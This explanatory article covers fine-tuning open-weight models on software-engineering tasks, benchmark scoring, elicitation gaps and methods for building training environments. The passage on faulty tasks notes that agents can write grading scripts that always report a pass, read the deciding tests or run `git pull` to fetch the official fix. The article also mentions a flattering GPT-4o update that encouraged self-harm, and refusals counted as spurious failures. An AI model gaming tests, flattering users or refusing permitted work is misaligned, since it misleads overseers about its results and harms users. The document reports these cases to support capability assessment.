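# Fine-tuning open-weight models on software-engineering tasks as a way of eliciting capability

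## Released weights, coding agents and the elicitation gap

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and train further. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change programs on a computer. Since late 2024, groups outside the companies that build open-weight models have trained them on repair tasks from real software projects and raised their scores as coding agents several-fold. This makes it harder to judge what a released model can do, because an assessor tests it at one moment and other people can keep training it for as long as copies exist.

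### What a download makes possible

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers it uses to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the outputs, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, though often without the training data or code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

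Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a new, much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, the training program takes an example text, computes the probability the model assigned to each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over hundreds or thousands of examples.

Full-parameter fine-tuning lets every weight move. It needs far more memory than running the model does, because the usual training algorithm stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the cheap alternative. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

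$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ of size 4,096 × 16 and $A$ of size 16 × 4,096, the correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many, but it can only take a restricted form. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

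Fine-tuning an open-weight model into a competitive coding agent no longer requires a large laboratory. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for a 32-billion-parameter model at about $2,000, including data generation.

### The loop that makes a model an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a control loop. It sends the model a description of the task and of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning and a command, for instance to search the project for a function name. The scaffold runs the command in a container (an isolated copy of the software and everything it depends on), adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back for the next step. This goes on until the model issues a command to submit, or until it reaches a limit on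 steps or tokens.

SWE-agent, the scaffold that Shen and colleagues used, needs only a file viewer, a file editor, a command line and a way to submit in its plain configuration. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the thoughts, commands, outputs and final patch, which is a list of code lines to add and delete. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected trajectories for training, and the successful ones averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens.

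Shen and colleagues point out that a model cannot work as a coding agent unless it can reliably write valid tool calls, whatever else it can do. A very low agent score may therefore reflect a lack of programming knowledge or repeated errors in the command format, and the score alone does not show which.

### One task, from the issue to the hidden tests

Most scores in this field come from SWE-bench and its offshoots. Jimenez and colleagues built the original benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request that resolved it (a code change that the project's maintainers accepted). The average issue is 195 words long. The average codebase has about 438,000 lines, and the human solution changes an average of 33 lines.

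Some of those tasks were unfair. One, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, was based on an issue about the software ignoring an option, but to pass the test, a solution had to produce a deprecation warning whose exact wording was not in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for such defects to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. Annotators judged that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes to fix, and only 45 more than an hour.

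One task that passed the screening concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The issue, a few lines long, shows a script that passes the text "(2\*x)/(x-1)" to a function named `kernS` and the resulting error, which is that the function reads a variable called `kern` before it has a value. The agent gets only this text and the codebase. A sensible run would search for `kernS`, open the file, execute the script to reproduce the crash, change the function so it no longer reads the variable too early, execute the script again and submit.

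Then the grading program applies the patch and runs tests that the agent never saw. One of them checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. This is a fail-to-pass test, meaning it fails on the old code and passes once the human fix is in. A patch that suppressed the error and returned nothing would fail it. The grading program also runs pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, to catch patches that repair the bug by breaking something else. A patch gets credit only if it passes every test of both kinds.

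In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark as a measure of the frontier because of contamination and other faults. It is still the usual benchmark for experiments on open-weight models, most of which report before-and-after scores on it.

### Three ways of counting success

Agents are erratic. The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a score means little until one knows how many attempts stand behind it. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of four tasks:

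| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Verifier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | attempt 2: pass |
| B | fail | pass | fail | pass | attempt 4: pass |
| C | fail | fail | pass | fail | attempt 1: fail |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | attempt 3: fail |

The score pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt. Averaged over all sixteen attempts it is 7/16, or 44%. (An evaluator who ran only the first column would have reported 25%, which is a good reason to average.) The score pass@4 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts: three out of four, 75%. For values of $k$ in between, the usual estimate for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts is

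$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Task C, with one success in four, therefore counts as one half towards pass@2.

A high pass@k is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which attempt worked, and nobody has the hidden tests for a new bug. The third score, best@k, therefore uses a verifier, which is a model or a set of generated tests that picks the most promising of several attempts. Best@k is the share of tasks solved by the attempt the verifier picks. In the table, the verifier misses the one good attempt at task C, so best@4 is 50%. Best@4 can never exceed pass@4, and it would equal pass@1 on average if the verifier picked at random.

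### Elicitation, and the gap it leaves

Elicitation means getting a model to show the ability it has. Definitions differ on whether further training counts. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds and groups of cooperating model instances, but not training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes fine-tuning, and sets the target at the score a model would reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would attempt.

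The evaluation guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also include training. METR distinguishes spurious failures, such as refusing a task or submitting an answer without checking it, from real ones, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A small amount of training removes the spurious failures, which come from the model's habits and would otherwise make it look less capable than it is.

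The elicitation gap is the best score reachable from a model with a stated set of methods, minus the score its assessor obtained. Write $S(e)$ for the model's score on a fixed benchmark under method $e$, $a$ for what the assessor did, and $E$ for the set of methods allowed:

$$\text{gap}(E) = \max_{e \in E} S(e) - S(a)$$

Enlarging $E$ can raise the gap or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The gap is undefined unless $E$ is stated. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes the same point about scores in general, arguing that a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it is a claim about one test configuration.

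Changing the scaffold alone can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI found that GPT-4's published results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that pasted retrieved files into the prompt to 28.3% with a better one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. Some of that difference comes from extra computation and from prompts written for this benchmark, so it probably won't all carry over to other work. Scores for more recent models still vary with the scaffold. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, reports a spread on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

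Training widens the elicitation gap $E$ further. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The score rose to 32.0% when a verifier chose among the model's attempts. The gap for that model is therefore 13.6 points without the verifier and 25 points with it.

An early experiment by METR (2024) suggests that the gain from further training depends heavily on the starting point. On 195 agent tasks, GPT-4 solved 5% before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, while the June 2023 release solved 30% in the same simple scaffold. METR raised this to 38% by adding better tools and a model trained to choose among actions, but the further gain was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that large improvements are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an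 agent. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid service, which offered supervised training and probably adjusted only a fraction of the parameters. It warned that full access to the weights might yield substantially larger gains.

Fine-tuning can also improve the format of a model's output without adding much ability. After Jimenez and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model, 54% of its patches applied cleanly to the codebase, against 43% for Claude 2, the best closed model in their original comparison. But the fine-tuned model resolved only 0.7% of the issues, compared with about 2% for Claude 2.

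### Why release changes the assessor's job

A closed model changes only when its developer modifies it or when a customer uses fine-tuning access that the developer sells. In both cases the developer controls which methods are available, can repeat its tests, and can restore an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, every existing copy would still work.

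Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it on any data, with any algorithm, at any later date, without telling anyone. An assessor of a closed model can reasonably evaluate one version with one set of tools, and test again when either changes. For an open-weight model, that evaluation covers only the model as first released. The measured score is a lower bound on the model's capability, and how much further others can raise it depends on their budgets and on methods that may not exist yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

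The contrast has limits, because a thief who copies closed weights can do everything that a downloader can. METR and Google DeepMind both name theft as a reason to include fine-tuning in tests of closed models. An assessor who does so for this reason is guarding against a security failure, whereas training by outsiders is an ordinary use of an open-weight model.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there is always some way to improve a model's score on a task, so there is no clear point at which to stop eliciting capability.

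### Why coding scores enter the assessment of research ability

Assessors concerned that AI systems could speed up AI research have practical reasons to study coding agents. Much of that research consists of changing large codebases, running experiments and finding out why they failed, and an agent goes through a similar loop on a SWE-bench task. Tests can also grade the agent's code automatically, whereas judging a research idea takes an expert's time.

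In the 2024 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, the ability to complete software-engineering tasks unaided was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of that ability, but cautioned that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what the autonomy category was meant to capture and that other evaluations had to supplement it. Direct tests of research were scarce at the time. Only one of METR's 195 tasks was a machine-learning experiment, in which the agent had to fine-tune an image classifier.

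## Turning code repositories into training environments

Training a coding agent takes thousands of tasks that a program can grade. A training environment is a repository in a runnable container, with a task description and tests that check whether an agent solved the task. The shortage of such environments was the first obstacle for outside groups. A bug fix from 2019 often runs only with the versions of Python and its libraries that were current at the time, and somebody has to find out which ones. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,008 training tasks alongside SWE-bench, but these tasks had no runnable environments. Developers could use them to train a model to copy the human fixes, but could not test an agent's own fixes.

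### Real issues and human tests

SWE-Gym (December 2024) applied the SWE-bench method to other repositories. Pan and colleagues found 358 established Python projects on GitHub that had more than 500 stars and 500 pull requests and met other conditions. A script then extracted 64,689 candidate tasks, each with an issue, a snapshot of the code and a set of tests.

Making the snapshots run was the slow part. The team chose 11 repositories with many candidate tasks and worked out the dependencies from configuration files, build scripts and documentation from the time of each snapshot. They sorted the tasks by version number to avoid repeating the same setup. Then they ran the tests with and without the human fix, and kept a task only if the fix made more tests pass. This took about 200 hours of the researchers' time and 10,000 CPU core hours, and it left 2,438 tasks. Each task has its own container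 image, and the images total 6 TB.

Those 2,438 tasks are under 4% of the candidates, but that figure is not a success rate, because the team never tried to build environments for the other 347 repositories. Nearly a third of the tasks come from pandas, a data-analysis library. The average human-written fix changes about 70 lines, twice as many as in SWE-bench.

### Working backwards from commits

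The SWE-bench method needs developers to have written an issue describing the bug, a pull request linked to that issue, and a test. Many code changes lack at least one of these. In April 2025, Jain, Singh and colleagues (*R2E-Gym*) started instead from commits, the individual changes recorded in a project's history, and used a language model to supply whatever was missing.

The team first filtered for small, focused changes. A commit could touch at most five files and 100 lines outside the tests, and a language model then judged the commits that passed. To install the old code, a script tried combinations of Python and library versions until one worked. People still had to steer this step, and the team says it is hard to scale.

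Next they ran the project's tests on the code before and after the commit and looked for tests that went from failing to passing. If a commit came without tests, a language model was shown the correct fix and wrote some. Finally, a model wrote the issue text. A model given only the code change tends to write a vague description, so the team also gave it the failing tests and their error messages. They told it to describe the failure and the expected behaviour as a person would, without naming the tests or revealing the solution.

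One generated issue, for the image library Pillow, reports that thumbnails of JPEG images miss an optimisation and includes a four-line script that shows the problem. Its title is "Calling `load()` Before `draft()` Causes `draft()` to Fail for JPEG Images". A user would be unlikely to know this cause, and it gives an agent most of the information it needs to fix the bug.

The method produced 8,135 tasks, more than 2.5 times as many as the team could have collected from GitHub issues. For training, they removed every repository that also appears in SWE-bench, which left 4,578 tasks from ten repositories.

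### Breaking code that works

Also in April 2025, *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) reversed the order of work by first getting the current version of a project to run and then adding new bugs to it. A single environment can therefore serve hundreds of tasks.

SWE-smith used popular Python packages, excluding the 12 repositories in SWE-bench. For each package, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to install the project and run its tests, at an average cost of $0.72. A researcher then read the agent's record, extracted the commands that had worked and checked that more than 80% of the existing tests passed. This process succeeded for 128 repositories and was abandoned for 17.

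Yang and colleagues then made candidate bugs by these methods:

- A language model changes a working function so that it contains a logical error.
- A language model sees only a function's header and description and writes the body again from scratch. Nobody asks it for a bug, but its version often contains one.
- A program edits the syntax tree, which is the code's grammatical structure, for example by deleting a loop or swapping the two branches of a condition.
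- A language model undoes an old pull request. Reversing the change mechanically usually fails, because later work has moved the surrounding code.
- A program merges several bugs that have already passed validation.

A candidate became a task only if it broke at least one of the project's own previously passing tests and the test run finished within two minutes.

| Method | Candidates | Tasks kept | Yield | Model cost per candidate | Rated difficulty (1 to 9) |
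|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate error by a model | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3.3 |
| Function rewritten by a model | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 5.3 |
| Syntax-tree edit | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% | none | 3.6 |
| Pull request undone | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 4.9 |
| Several bugs merged | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% | none | 5.7 |
| All | 100,074 | 50,137 | 50.1% | | |

An appendix to the paper gives 13.18% for undone pull requests, but the counts work out to 33.8%. The difficulty ratings come from a model trained on the time estimates that OpenAI's annotators gave for SWE-bench tasks. On the same scale, SWE-bench averages 5.0 and SWE-Gym 5.6.

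Candidates fail mostly because the change was harmless or because no test covers that part of the code. Shuffling the order of the functions in a class broke a test in 47 of 2,504 tries, because that order rarely matters in Python. Swapping the branches of a condition broke one about half the time. To check the pull-request method, Yang and colleagues used it to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from the web framework Django. They recovered 92, and 84 of those broke the same tests as the originals.

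### One bug, from intact function to validated task

The function below is invented, but the steps are the ones that Yang and colleagues describe. Suppose a project contains this code and its environment already runs:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    """Return the number of pages needed to show all items."""
    full, rest = divmod(items, per_page)
    return full + 1 if rest else full
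```

With 21 items and 10 per page, `divmod` gives two full pages and a remainder of one, so the function returns 3. With 20 items there is no remainder, and it returns 2. The project has a test for each case.

A program finds the function and sends it to a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with a request for a subtle logical bug that will break existing tests. The prompt rules out syntax errors and comments that point to the bug. It also includes three suggestions drawn at random from a longer list, one of which is to mishandle an edge case. The model returns the function with a different last line:

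```python
    return full + 1
```

The program saves the difference as a patch, applies it to the repository and runs the tests. The 21-item test still passes, but the 20-item test now fails because the function returns 3. The candidate therefore qualifies. The 20-item test becomes the fail-to-pass test, and the 21-item test becomes a pass-to-pass test.

A language model then writes the issue. It receives the patch, the code of a failing test, the test output and a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as a style example, along with instructions not to explain the cause of the bug. For example, it might write that `page_count(20, 10)` returns 3 when the user expected 2. The buggy repository, the issue and the two lists of tests make up the finished task.

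Yang and colleagues timed the process on Flask, a web framework they used only as a case study because it belongs to SWE-bench. Writing the installation instructions took a person 10 minutes. The model produced 402 candidates in 23 minutes for $2.47. Validation took another 14 minutes and kept 267. For SWE-bench, an estimated 38 hours of work on Flask had produced 11 tasks from 2,434 pull requests.

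The artificial bugs also reach more of the code. Between them, they break 422 of Flask's 474 tests, whereas the 11 SWE-bench tasks break 15 of 207. Developers write most tests together with code that already works, so no accepted change in the project's history makes those tests fail.

### Do synthetic tasks train a model as well as real ones?

Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 successful agent runs from tasks with real GitHub issues, and another on 400 from tasks with generated issues and tests. The models solved 28.0% and 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a difference of one task in 500. Sampling error on 500 tasks is about two percentage points at that level, so the result is evidence against a large penalty for using generated issues and tests, but a small one could easily go undetected. The bugs were real in both sets, because developers had written the code before and after each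 commit.

Yang and colleagues compared four methods of creating artificial bugs. They drew 1,000 tasks from each method, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful runs from each method. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on undone pull requests solved 9.2%, the one trained on rewritten functions 8.8%, and the one trained on syntax-tree edits 8.6%. The margins of error are about 1.7 points, so these three scores are indistinguishable. The model trained on deliberate errors solved only 5.7%. Most of the deliberate errors the team sampled were trivial, such as two swapped variable assignments. Deliberate errors make up 36% of the dataset's 50,137 tasks, so its size may overstate its value for training.

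To compare kinds of issue text, the team took 600 bugs made by undoing pull requests, described each in four ways, and trained a model on 259 successful runs for each version. Training on the original human-written issues gave a score of 7.8%, model-written issues 7.7%, a failing test with its output 7.3%, and fixed templates 6.4%. These differences are within the margin of error, but the trained models differed clearly in behaviour. The model trained on model-written issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 benchmark runs. The one trained on issues containing the failing test did so in only 127, presumably because its training examples had never required that step.

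Synthetic tasks therefore look like an adequate substitute at this scale, with small models, a few hundred training runs and scores mostly below 10%. Neither team directly compared artificial bugs with ordinary SWE-bench-style tasks, because even the undone pull requests were reconstructed by a language model inside a newer version of the code.

### Real tasks without the manual work

By 2026, language models had become good enough at installing old software that developers could return to real issues on a much larger scale. In March, Fu, Wu and colleagues (*daVinci-Env*, 2026) released OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 environments from 12,800 Python repositories. They started with about 572,000 pull requests and kept roughly 8%. Yang and colleagues put the corresponding figure for SWE-bench at 2.5%.

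A pull request had to come from a Python project with at least five stars, have a linked issue with a description, and change code outside the tests. Several agents, all running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2, then worked on each pull request. The first read the project's documentation and build files for installation hints. Another wrote the instructions for building the container, starting from prepared images for each version of Python. A third wrote the grading script, selecting the tests that belonged to the issue and adding new ones where the pull request left cases uncovered.

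The pipeline ran the grading script twice, once on the buggy code, where it had to fail, and once with the human fix, where it had to pass. Another agent read the logs of both runs. If either result was wrong, it told the responsible agent what to repair or abandoned the task as unfixable. If both were right, it checked that the tests had really run, since an agent told to produce a passing script can write one that always reports a pass. The whole job took about two weeks on 64 machines.

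Others have built sets of similar size. Fu and colleagues list SWE-rebench with 21,300 tasks, its second version with 32,700, and Scale-SWE with 100,000, of which about 20,000 are public.

### Bugs that arise by accident

Deliberately planted bugs tend to be small and confined to one place, while many real ones are side effects of other work. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) imitated the real kind. They took the 128 repositories that Yang and colleagues had prepared and told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to invent a new feature and add it without breaking what already worked. If the finished feature broke an existing test, the repository in that state became a task. If no test broke, the agent had to keep changing the code until one did. In one case, the agent added a token counter and a test failed in a seemingly unrelated part of the project.

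Claude Sonnet 4 itself solved 41.4% of these tasks, compared with 65.9% for SWE-smith and 63.5% for R2E-Gym. The lower solve rate may mean that the tasks are harder or that more of them are faulty. The mix of bug types is closer to that of real repositories than SWE-smith's mix, in which faulty logic and conditions dominate. But the patches that introduce accidental bugs are much larger than the changes in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 4,376 tokens and 4.2 files compared with 394 tokens and 1.2 files.

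Training on accidental bugs has brought modest gains so far. Sonwane and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,621 runs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, which took it to 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Another 1,200 runs on accidental bugs raised the score to 51.9%. The same number of extra runs from R2E-Gym gave 50.7%, from SWE-smith 50.5%, and from bugs that an agent had planted on purpose 49.9%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the accidental bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. The team also points out that the method is inherently limited because agents will break less by accident as they improve.

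*SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one production system for many programming languages. An agent builds each environment, which counts as ready once its tests run reliably and produce readable results, even if some fail. One component extends the SWE-smith method to other languages. Another produces faults that involve several modules, so the symptom appears far from the cause, and writes issue reports that describe only what a user would see. A third removes the implementation from a working repository and has an agent rebuild it from a written specification, which exercises planning over a whole codebase in a way that repairing a small bug does not.

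### What a task costs

Dividing each project's reported cost by its number of tasks gives very different figures:

| Set | Tasks | Reported cost | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 200 hours of labour, 10,000 core hours | 4.9 minutes of labour, 4.1 core hours |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | $1,360, about 20 hours of labour | 2.7¢, 1.4 seconds of labour |
| OpenSWE, construction | 45,320 | $891,000 | $19.66 |
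| OpenSWE, after curation | about 9,000 | $1,467,000 | about $163 |

On these numbers, an OpenSWE task costs more than 700 times as much as a SWE-smith task. Most of the difference comes from reuse, since a SWE-smith environment serves about 390 tasks, whereas OpenSWE builds a new one for every pull request. The cost difference per environment is far smaller. Yang and colleagues spent $160 on installation agents for 128 repositories, or $1.25 each, plus about eight minutes of a researcher's time. An OpenSWE environment costs roughly $20 and needs no manual setup. Reuse also explains the difference in storage. The SWE-smith images take up 295 GB, about 6 MB per task, while the SWE-Gym images take up about 2.5 GB per task.

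The $1,360 also excludes some costs. It covers $1,000 for generating bugs, $160 for installation and $200 for writing issues, but the $200 covered issue texts for only 10,000 bugs. At the reported 2.54¢ each, writing issues for all 50,137 bugs would bring the total to about $2,430, or just under 5¢ per task. All three items are payments for model calls, so the total excludes labour and the machine time for testing 100,000 candidates. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 20 hours of labour would add $1,000 to SWE-smith, and the 200 hours that Pan and colleagues worked would come to $10,000, or about $4 per SWE-Gym task.

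The OpenSWE total includes work that the others do not count. Beyond the $891,000 for construction, Fu and colleagues spent $576,000 on having a model attempt the tasks and on selecting the useful ones. This produced about 13,000 successful agent runs for training. A developer who starts from SWE-smith still has to pay for such runs. Pan and colleagues put a single attempt by a frontier model at $1 or more, which is far more than the cost of building a SWE-smith task.

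An OpenSWE task contains a problem that somebody actually had, in the code as it stood at the time, while a SWE-smith task may contain a bug made by swapping two variables.

### Faulty tasks

Running the tests before and after the fix catches broken installations, but it cannot show whether the issue specifies the behavior the tests require. Fu and colleagues describe a task that no honest solution can pass. According to the issue, the program should check a full commit hash, the long identifier of a saved version, but the tests require it to accept the first seven characters. The scikit-learn task that required a warning with unstated wording had a similar problem.

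Trivial tasks are at the other extreme. In another of their examples, the issue names the file to edit and the string to replace, so the agent has nothing to find out.

To remove both kinds, Fu and colleagues had the open-weight model GLM-4.7 attempt every task four times, and kept only tasks that it solved once or twice. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that a task survives is

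$$P(\text{kept}) = 4p(1-p)^3 + 6p^2(1-p)^2$$

The filter removes every unsolvable task, but it also removes most of the hardest usable ones. It keeps about 19% of sound tasks that the model solves 5% of the time, compared with 63% of those it solves half the time and 5% of those it solves 90% of the time. Which tasks are hardest depends on the model used for sampling. About a fifth of the OpenSWE environments passed the filter.

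It is not clear how much this selection helps. Fu and colleagues attribute part of their models' performance to it, but their main experiments vary the amount and source of the data and keep the filter in place. Yang and colleagues trained on four sets of 500 runs with increasing rated difficulty and got 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no trend. The two results are compatible because the difficulty ratings estimate how long a fix would take a person, not how often a particular model succeeds.

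Leaked answers are harder to filter out, because the agent's run ends in a correct patch and looks like a success. In SWE-smith, the tests that decide the outcome are in the repository while the agent works, so it can run them before writing a fix to see what is broken. Yang and colleagues also did not check their issue texts for vague descriptions or hints at the solution. They consider the tasks suitable for training but not for evaluation, and suggest deleting the deciding tests before using the tasks as a benchmark. An agent may also download the official fix by running `git pull`, which fetches later versions of a project. Fu and colleagues deleted every run that contained this command.

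A task that works on one machine may not work on another. When Fu and colleagues ran the 21,300 SWE-rebench environments on their own cluster, the official fix did not run correctly in about 2,500 of them, so they excluded those.

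## Fine-tuning on successful agent runs

The simplest way to use a set of training environments is to have a strong model (the teacher) attempt the tasks and train a weaker model (the student) to imitate the runs that passed the tests. Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because it samples many runs and rejects the failures. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith all relied on it, and by 2026 other groups had found they could drop parts of it.

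### The algorithm

The developer needs a student, a teacher, a scaffold and a set of tasks, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the teacher on every task, once or several times, and record each run.
2. Apply the final patch from each run and run the task's tests.
3. Discard every run whose patch fails.
4. Keep no more than a fixed number of successful runs for any one task.
5. Fine-tune the student to reproduce what the teacher wrote in the remaining runs.

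When the teacher model is weak, most of its runs fail and go unused. Pan and colleagues recorded 6,048 runs to get 491 successes, about 12 attempts per success. On an easier subset of 230 tasks, GPT-4o solved 8.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29.1% under the same settings. A few months later, Yang and colleagues used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts on SWE-smith tasks.

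The limit on runs per task corrects a bias towards easy tasks. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at every task. A task it solves 90% of the time yields 27 successful runs on average, and one it solves 5% of the time yields 1.5. With a limit of two runs per task, the averages become 2 and about 1.2.

Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own successful runs and tried several limits on the number of runs per task. The model solved 9.3% of SWE-bench Lite after training on all 172 successful runs, 9.7% with a limit of two per task, which left 62 runs, and 7.7% with a limit of three. The difference between 9.3% and 9.7% is one task in 300, so the clearest benefit of the limit of two is shorter training. Yang and colleagues found that tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse, so they set a limit of three runs per task, which cut their training set from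 6,457 runs to 5,016.

The runs must also be in a format that the student can use. In the SWE-smith project, the teachers issued commands through a function-calling interface, while the student had to write them between XML tags. The team converted every run to the student's format because training on the original records did not work. Shen and colleagues found that their trained models performed significantly worse in a scaffold with even subtly different conventions. An assessor who tests such a model in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore underestimate its capability.

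Some runs are too long for the student's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. About 23% of SWE-smith runs exceed 32,000 tokens, and developers usually cut off the end. Shen and colleagues tested the effect by training models on three sets of 3,000 runs. Models trained on runs that fit completely scored 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Those trained on randomly chosen overlong runs, cut off at 32,000 tokens, scored 37.5%, while those trained on overlong runs that lost only their last few steps scored 43.0%. The team suspects that longer runs come from harder tasks, and that the lost steps are mostly the routine work of submitting a patch.

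### What the student learns from a run

A recorded run is a sequence of tokens, $x_1, x_2, \dots$, in which the teacher's thoughts and commands alternate with text from the scaffold. Let $m_i = 1$ if the teacher wrote token $i$, and $m_i = 0$ if the token came from the task description or a tool. Write $D$ for the set of retained runs and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student computes with weights $\theta$. The training program adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the loss

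$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{x \in D} \sum_i m_i \, \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{\sum_{x \in D} \sum_i m_i}$$

A token that the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the upper sum. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

The factor $m_i$ masks the tool output. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mask so that the student learns to choose actions instead of predicting what a program will print. In the example of the faulty `page_count` function from the previous section, the teacher writes a command that prints `page_count(20, 10)`, and the tool returns 3. The loss trains the student to write the command but not to predict the 3. The 3 still appears in the text before the teacher's next thought, so the student learns how to respond to it.

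This loss gives equal weight to everything the teacher wrote in a successful run. If the teacher opened five irrelevant files before it found the bug, the student learns to imitate those steps too. Failed runs contribute nothing, even if most of their steps were sensible.

### Three projects on the same base models

The first projects all fine-tuned models from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a family of open-weight coding models from Alibaba. They updated all of the weights and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified. The scores below are for one attempt per task.

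| | SWE-Gym | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the training set | 491 | 3,321 | 5,016 |
| Teacher | GPT-4o (424 runs), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | OpenHands | a simplified version of OpenHands | SWE-agent |
| 7B model after training | 10.6% | 19.0% | 15.2% (about 2,000 runs) |
| 32B model before training | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| 32B model after training | 20.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% |

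Pan and colleagues stopped at 491 runs because of their budget. These runs cover only 294 different tasks, and 155 of the runs come from a single project, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter model solved almost three times as many issues after fine-tuning as before. Training used two to eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors.

Jain and colleagues collected nearly seven times as many runs, from 2,048 tasks, and used only the stronger of the two teachers. Their model scored 34.4%, a nominal gain of 27.4 points over a starting score of 7.0%. But that starting score matches the one Pan and colleagues measured in the standard OpenHands scaffold, so some of the gain may come from the simplified scaffold.

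Yang and colleagues reported the largest gain, 33.4 points, which closed about 65% of the gap between the student's original score and the 58.2% its teacher scored in the same scaffold. The scaffold helped by removing all but the five most recent tool outputs from the student's context. Shen and colleagues report only 32.6% for SWE-smith training on the same base model, in a comparison that required agents to fit their full history within 32,000 tokens.

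The three projects differed in their tasks, teacher, scaffold and number of runs, so their headline scores do not show which tasks are best for training. Yang and colleagues tried a fairer comparison by training the 32-billion-parameter model on 500 successful runs. It scored 28.2%, compared with 20.6% for SWE-Gym's 491 runs. Their reported lead over R2E-Gym at a similar size was 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much.

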